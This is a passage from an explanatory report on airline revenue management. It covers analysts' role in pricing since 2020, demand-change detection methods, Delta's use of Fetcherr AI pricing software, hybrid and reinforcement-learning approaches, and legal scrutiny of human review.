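Average fares are weak evidence that airlines avoided panic discounting. In the second quarter of 2020, United's average domestic one-way fare fell only 10 percent, to $228, and Delta's 14 percent, to $208, according to Skift's *Airlines Tweak Their Pricing Strategies to Adopt New Ways to Boost Revenue*. Demand had fallen more than 70 percent on many routes. Analysts may have kept the cheapest fares closed, but the few remaining passengers may have had urgent reasons to travel and paid whatever the airline asked.

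Analysts plausibly did better than the software alone in the first months, when its forecasts were wrong by a factor of ten or more. A person needs no special skill to improve on a forecast of 100 passengers when 5 are turning up. The analysts' advantage is less certain in the recovery, when they had to judge how much demand would return in each market and when.

Analysts also had more work and sometimes fewer colleagues to share it with. PROS's *Change Management Amid Crisis (Airlines)* describes airlines merging jobs after furloughs, so an analyst who had only managed forecasts might also have to learn to control the optimizer and set prices. The extra tasks may have led to more mistakes, as they did in Bendoly's experiments.

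### Detecting a change automatically

The collapse of March 2020 was obvious without software. *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (2026) applied a detection method to airline network data from that month. The method raised an alarm on March 18 using cancellation rates, on March 24 using how flights were divided among routes, and on March 26 using how the network was connected. The first alarm came a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on March 11. Automatic detection is more useful for smaller changes, or for finding which of thousands of markets are starting to recover.

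Airlines usually detect changes in demand with simple alerts. *Demand change detection in airline revenue management* (Gatti Pinheiro, Fiig and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that flags a flight if its load factor is more than five percentage points above or below last year's. A narrow threshold produces many false alarms, and a wide one misses real changes. The alert also ignores price, so it may flag a flight as unusually popular when the airline has just been selling seats at lower fares.

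Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amadeus, instead calculate how likely the observed bookings would be if the forecast were right, given the prices on offer. If the likelihood falls outside an expected range, the method signals a change. It also combines flights, which makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose the forecast is two bookings a week for each flight and demand suddenly halves. One booking on one flight is weak evidence of a change, because one or none would occur in 41 percent of weeks even if the forecast were right. But if 20 flights together get 20 bookings instead of 40, the chance of a total that low under the original forecast is less than one in a thousand.

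In simulations, the method detected rises and falls in the number of customers and in their willingness to pay. The researchers derived a formula for the method's performance under simplified conditions, and the formula remained accurate in more complex ones. These are simulated results, so they don't show how much revenue an airline would gain from the alerts.

Rennie and colleagues compare a flight's whole booking curve with those of similar flights. Early in the booking period, their method first extends each curve to departure using a standard statistical forecast. It then measures how close each curve is to the center of the group in both shape and height. It flags curves that are too far from the center, using a threshold set by repeatedly resampling the booking curves. It then removes the flagged curves and repeats the calculation, because one extreme flight can hide another.

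In simulations, the method found unusual flights more reliably than methods that looked at each point in time separately or ignored the order of the bookings. Extending the booking curves also improved detection of some kinds of unusual demand. But the method assumes that most flights in the group are normal. In April 2020, a flight whose bookings had collapsed would have looked normal among the others, while a comparison with 2019 would have flagged almost every flight.

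If an analyst is responsible for 2,000 departures and a daily test for changes in demand wrongly flags 1 percent of them, the analyst has 20 false alarms to investigate every day. Making any such test stricter reduces false alarms but means it takes longer to detect a real change. Deciding when to update forecasts involves a similar choice. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Airline revenue management with demand forecast updating*, used two years of booking data from single flights and found that early updates could make forecasts slightly less accurate, while later ones consistently raised revenue.

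Even when an alarm is correct, the airline still doesn't know how long the change will last. If bookings halve because of a two-week strike, the airline should exclude those weeks from its history. But if the cause is a competitor opening a permanent base, excluding the new data would keep the forecast wrong until the exclusion ended. Bookings can look the same in both cases for the first few weeks, so someone has to find out why they fell.

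## Did airlines automate further after 2020?

Delta Air Lines has the fullest public record of any airline on giving AI more of its pricing work. In July 2025 it was pricing about 3 percent of its domestic fares with software from Fetcherr, an Israeli startup, and planned to reach 20 percent by the end of the year, according to Constellation Research's *Delta starting to scale its AI-driven dynamic pricing system* (2025). Delta does not appear to have published a later figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the target.

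### What Delta's software decides

Delta first disclosed the software in the fall of 2024 and compared it to a "super analyst" helping its revenue management staff, The Points Guy reported. In July 2025 three senators asked Delta for details in a letter that the office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025) published. They mainly worried that Delta would charge each customer the most that person would pay. They also asked how many passengers a day saw prices that the software had set or informed, and whether the 20 percent referred to advertised fares, purchased fares or routes.

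How much analysts' work changed depends on what the percentages measure. The Points Guy described the 3 percent as a share of routes, not fares. If Delta gave Fetcherr whole routes, a few analysts' jobs may have changed a great deal, but most analysts would have noticed little difference if it gave Fetcherr a few fares on every route.

Peter Carter, a Delta Air Lines executive, replied to the senators in a letter that the airline published as *Delta responds to misinformation around AI pricing* (2025). He wrote that the software combines purchasing data for particular routes and flights, forecasts demand, and recommends raising or lowering fares. He called it a "decision-support tool" and said that analysts "oversee and fine-tune" its recommendations. He did not give the passenger numbers or explain the 20 percent in the letter.

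"Oversee and fine-tune" could mean that analysts must approve each new fare before it goes on sale, or that fares take effect unless an analyst steps in. Delta's analysts could hardly approve fares one by one on a large scale. Carter wrote that tens of millions of fares are on sale at any time. If there are 20 million, 20 percent is 4 million, and a team of 200 analysts would have 20,000 each. Delta also files fares several times a day. The analysts could instead approve recommendations in groups or look only at unusual ones.

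In a November 2025 letter, members of the House of Representatives asked whether Delta accepted Fetcherr's recommendations by default, whether it had automated their acceptance for any fares, and whether its analysts' responsibilities had changed (Office of Rep. Chuy García, 2025). Delta does not appear to have answered publicly.

The claims about revenue are just as hard to check. Glen Hauenstein, then Delta's president, called the results "encouraging" in July 2025 and said the system was still in a test phase. The senators also quoted a testimonial on Fetcherr's website in which he called the initial effect on unit revenue (revenue relative to the seats flown) "amazingly favorable". Neither statement gave a percentage or explained how Delta had chosen the flights for comparison.

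Delta's overall results can't show whether the pricing software raised revenue. On its July 2026 earnings call, Delta Air Lines (2026) reported that domestic unit revenue had risen 12.4 percent in a year. In their prepared remarks, executives talked about strong demand and recovering higher fuel costs, and mentioned AI only for a digital assistant and baggage handling. If, for example, the software priced 20 percent of domestic sales and raised revenue on them by 2 percent, it would add 0.4 percent to domestic revenue, too little to detect in a 12.4 percent rise.

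In August 2026 Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that AI could lift the company's profitability by 50 percent over several years, according to WBAP's *Delta's AI Bet Could Add Billions And Lift Profitability 50%* (2026). His forecast includes cost cuts and better operations as well as pricing.

### Other airlines

Fetcherr's other clients include WestJet, Azul, VivaAerobus and Virgin Atlantic, according to the House members' letter. Virgin Atlantic also uses software from a rival, FLYR, to price seat selection. FLYR's *Analysts Leverage Technology to Go Beyond Revenue Management* credits that software with raising the airline's seating revenue by more than 10 percent. If seat fees made up 2 percent of an airline's revenue, a 10 percent gain would add 0.2 percent to the total.

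In April 2026, a customer on the way to a funeral complained that a JetBlue fare had gone up, and the airline's social media account suggested clearing the browser's cache and cookies. JetBlue then called that reply an error, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gallego asks JetBlue about surveillance pricing after social media trip-up*, and said it did not use AI or personal data "to set individual pricing", according to index.vn's *Lawmakers question JetBlue about surveillance pricing allegations*. The denial leaves open whether JetBlue uses AI to set fares that are the same for everyone, as Delta says it does.

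Air Canada was more explicit about human control when it let analysts accept, change or ignore its machine-learning model's corrections during the pandemic.

| Airline | Use of AI | Analysts' role | Published evidence of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Recommends some domestic fares | "Oversee and fine-tune" | Favorable comments, no figure |
| Virgin Atlantic | Prices seat selection; also a Fetcherr client | Not public | FLYR's claim of over 10% more seating revenue |
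| Air Canada | Recommends forecast corrections | Accept, change or ignore them | Forecasts over 25% more accurate before the pandemic; effect on revenue unknown |
| JetBlue | Denies using AI to set individual prices | Not public | None |

These airlines are letting software make more of the recommendations, though Delta and Air Canada, at least, say that analysts can still change them. No large airline appears to have announced that it has stopped using analysts, and Southwest was still advertising for them in 2026. It is much less clear that the new software earns more. Western Airlines' 1987 test is still better public evidence than any of the claims in the table.

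### Continuous prices

Delta told the senators that it still files its fares publicly through ATPCO, the company that collects and distributes airlines' fares. Its software therefore changes the filed fares, or how often they change, but each customer pays one of those fares. Under continuous pricing, an airline could charge any amount, such as $320 when its filed fares are $250 and $400.

Fiig (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Airline Revenue Management*, gives the rule for choosing the amount. Fiig is chief scientist at Amadeus, which sells revenue management systems. The airline picks the price p that maximizes

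(p − bid price) × probability that the customer buys at p

The first part is the airline's gain from a sale, which is the price minus what the seat could earn later. Suppose the chance of a sale falls steadily from 100 percent at $0 to zero at $500. The table compares the best of two filed fares with the best continuous price, and gives the gain as an average per customer who asks for a price.

| Bid price | Better of $250 and $400 | Gain | Best continuous price | Gain |
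|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $250 | $75 | $300 | $80 |
| $140 | $250 | $55 | $320 | $65 |
| $160 | $400 | $48 | $330 | $58 |

With the two filed fares, raising the bid price from $100 to $140 doesn't change the customer's fare, but raising it again to $160 adds $150. The continuous price goes up by $20 with the first increase and $10 with the second.

Continuous pricing gives analysts' adjustments more effect. At the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, fares were so widely spaced that an adjustment often left the price unchanged. With continuous prices, even small corrections and small mistakes would change the fare.

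Continuous pricing can also account for competitors' current fares. Fiig and colleagues, including Barry Smith, one of DINAMO's inventors, pointed out in 2016 that conventional systems recommend the same price whatever rivals are offering. One simple remedy is a rule that opens or closes fare classes when a competitor does. In simulations by Lua in 2007, such rules generally reduced the airline's revenue and helped its competitor, because they ignored the airline's own revenue management strategy. Continuous pricing instead uses the competitor's fare to estimate the chance of a sale, and still includes the bid price in the calculation.

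Fiig and colleagues found substantial revenue gains in two simulators, but in 2016 they knew of no airline that had put the idea into practice. They expected the change to be difficult because ticketing, accounting and sales shared with other airlines all relied on filed fares.

In Fiig's 2026 version, the conventional system calculates a reference price that is the same for everyone, and an AI model raises or lowers it based on the context of each search. For example, travelers looking for a one-night midweek trip might be willing to pay up to $600 instead of $500. With a bid price of $100, the best price to charge them would be $350, so the AI model would add $50 to the reference price of $300.

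An analyst can't approve a price that a program calculates while the customer waits. The airline could let analysts set limits in advance, such as a maximum adjustment of $30, and check a sample of prices afterwards. The analysts would then supervise a rule rather than decide what to charge on a flight.

### Adding a learned correction to the forecast

Fiig recommends a similar combination for forecasting and summarizes a 2025 paper by Nanty, Fiig and two colleagues, *Enhanced demand forecasting by combining analytical models and machine learning models*. A conventional model makes the first forecast from a formula that links demand to price. An AI model then learns patterns in its errors. If the conventional model predicts 20 bookings for a flight but the airline usually gets 23 when a competitor is sold out, the AI model can learn to add three in those conditions.

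The researchers compared a conventional model, a pure AI model, and several hybrids that used AI for progressively more of the work. The hybrids were consistently the most accurate on realistic airline data.

The pure AI models did worse partly because they could wrongly learn that higher prices attract more customers. Airlines charge most at times like Christmas, when demand is strongest, so high fares and full planes often appear together in the records. The conventional formula rules out that mistake. Fiig adds that airlines don't have enough data, or enough variation in their prices, to train very large models well.

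Fiig's summary doesn't give the size of the improvement, and the researchers chose the best model by accuracy alone, which doesn't guarantee more revenue.

An AI model's learned correction does much the same job as an analyst's forecast adjustment, so an airline could easily correct twice for the same event. Suppose the model has learned about an annual trade fair and raises the full-fare forecast from 30 to 36. An analyst who then adds the usual 20 percent for the fair will raise it to 43. To avoid this, the software would have to show analysts what it has already corrected for.

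Nanty and Fiig have also worked on forecasts for new routes. They used a language model to find similar routes, a task that analysts did at the airline Schütze and colleagues studied. The model described each destination as a traveler would see it, and the researchers converted each description into a list of numbers, so that similar places had similar lists. They then looked for the closest match. This would probably pair one beach resort with another, but a description of a resort wouldn't include how many competitors fly there, so an analyst could usefully check the match before the airline relied on it.

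### Learning prices by trial and error

Reinforcement learning, a more radical alternative, doesn't need a model of demand. The program tries different prices, observes the revenue, and gradually favors the choices that worked. Bondoux, Nguyen, Fiig and colleagues explored the method in a 2020 paper, *Reinforcement learning applied to airline revenue management*.

Fiig now considers it impractical as a replacement for an airline's whole system. Fiig says Amadeus's research shows that the program needs decades of departures to earn about as much as a conventional system, even for a single daily flight whose demand never changes. Real demand would change many times over that period.

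The program also has to try prices that turn out to be bad. In the earlier example with a bid price of $100, the best price is $300. Trying $150 or $450 instead would cost the airline an average of $45 for every customer who asked.

Amadeus sells conventional systems, so it benefits if airlines believe that AI will add to those systems rather than replace them. Its result for a single flight also doesn't show how well a program could learn from many flights at once. An airline with 2,000 flights a day has 7,300 departures in less than four days, so the program would not need to wait 20 years for that much data. But those flights serve different markets, and the program would have to determine which patterns in one market apply to another.

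Some airlines are willing to use AI pricing from Fetcherr and FLYR on real sales. But this is weak evidence against Fiig, because Delta has not published the method behind its recommendations or a controlled comparison with its older system. Carter wrote that the software was designed to "enhance our existing fare pricing processes", which sounds closer to Fiig's hybrid than to a program that learns everything by trial.

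In other simulations, a reinforcement learning program competed with a conventional system and learned to offer aggressive last-minute discounts, which airlines seldom offer. An analyst would probably want to override them. The discounts might fill seats that would otherwise stay empty, but they could also lead customers to delay booking in the hope of a lower fare. A program could learn to account for that risk only if its simulated customers could change their habits, or if it ran on real flights long enough for the damage to appear in its data.

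### Assistants that choose what analysts see

Some companies are using AI to organize the analysts' work. Fiig describes assistants that would rank alerts, explain what is happening on a flight, recommend a response and automate some tasks. Analysts could question the assistants in ordinary language instead of setting up complicated rules. The assistants could also use outside information, such as event calendars and competitors' fares. In March 2026 Amadeus was still developing these features, and Fiig reported no results from airlines.

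FLYR describes a similar division of work in a product it already sells. The software prices flights automatically and flags those that may need an analyst's attention. FLYR says that analysts often agree with at least 90 percent of the software's prices, and that each analyst typically manages 20 to 40 markets.

A high rate of agreement with the software doesn't show that analysts checked the prices, because someone who approves everything without looking agrees 100 percent of the time. Suppose an analyst handles 30 markets, each with three flights a day on sale up to 330 days ahead. That is 29,700 departures. If the software flags 10 percent of them, reviewing each flagged departure for one minute would take about 50 hours. The analyst would have to review them in groups or accept many of the recommendations quickly.

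An airline could test whether its analysts judge prices for themselves by asking them, on a random sample of flights, to choose a price before they see the software's. If they agree with the software much less often on those flights, the usual 90 percent agreement rate partly reflects a habit of accepting the price they are shown.

The airline should include some flights the software did not flag. American's faulty software in 1988 probably lost only a few passengers per flight, so an assistant that looked for large deviations from the forecast might have flagged nothing.

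FLYR also lets analysts change a price directly, and presents this as an advantage over systems in which they change a forecast and can't tell how the price will change. In FLYR's example, an analyst adds $10 to the price of a group of flights because bookings are ahead of the expected curve. But the software already has those bookings, and if it has raised the price because of them, the analyst is adjusting for them a second time. Direct changes make more sense when the analyst has information the software lacks, such as news that a festival has just moved to another city.

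### Legal pressure and human review

Delta mentioned its analysts when it defended its software to the senators, so political pressure has given airlines a reason to keep people visibly in charge. Those people may still have little to do, because an airline can truthfully say that analysts oversee its prices even if they rarely change one.

Whether an analyst approves the fares may now matter in court. Eight plaintiffs have sued Delta, Fetcherr and Sabre in a federal court in Georgia and are seeking class-action status, according to *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing* (Novak, 2026). They allege that Delta sends customers' data to the two technology companies, whose AI systems "make automated decisions about consumers", including what to charge them. Delta told Novak on December 7, 2026, that it had never used, tested or planned a fare product that targets customers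 with individual prices based on personal data. That denial covers Delta's use of personal data but not whether an analyst approves the fares.

Regulators have also focused on personal data. On October 28, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies, including Delta, United and JetBlue, to explain whether and how they use such data to set prices (Wenk, 2026, *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*). The companies had 45 days from receiving the orders to respond.

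In August the FTC had proposed a policy under which using personal data to set individual prices without clear disclosure could count as deceptive or unfair (*FTC proposes enforcement policy statement on personalized pricing*, 2026). An analyst's approval would not replace the disclosure. An airline that used no personal data could presumably automate every fare without falling under the policy.

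Such rules could still affect human review indirectly. An analyst can review a fare offered to everyone before the airline files it, but there isn't time to review a price made for one shopper. If disclosure puts customers off, airlines may prefer to keep filing common fares, which would leave analysts a chance to intervene.

Competition law may give airlines a stronger reason to keep people involved. In November 2026, two ticket buyers accused six US airlines, including Delta, United and American, of keeping fares high by sharing pricing information through ATPCO, according to Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*. A year earlier, the House members had raised the concern that competing airlines might be illegally conspiring to fix prices if they used the same AI pricing models.

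An airline that accepted every recommendation from a supplier its competitors also used might find it harder to show that it had set its fares independently. Records of which recommendations its analysts rejected, and why, would help it show this. The records would also let the airline check whether the rejections had raised revenue.
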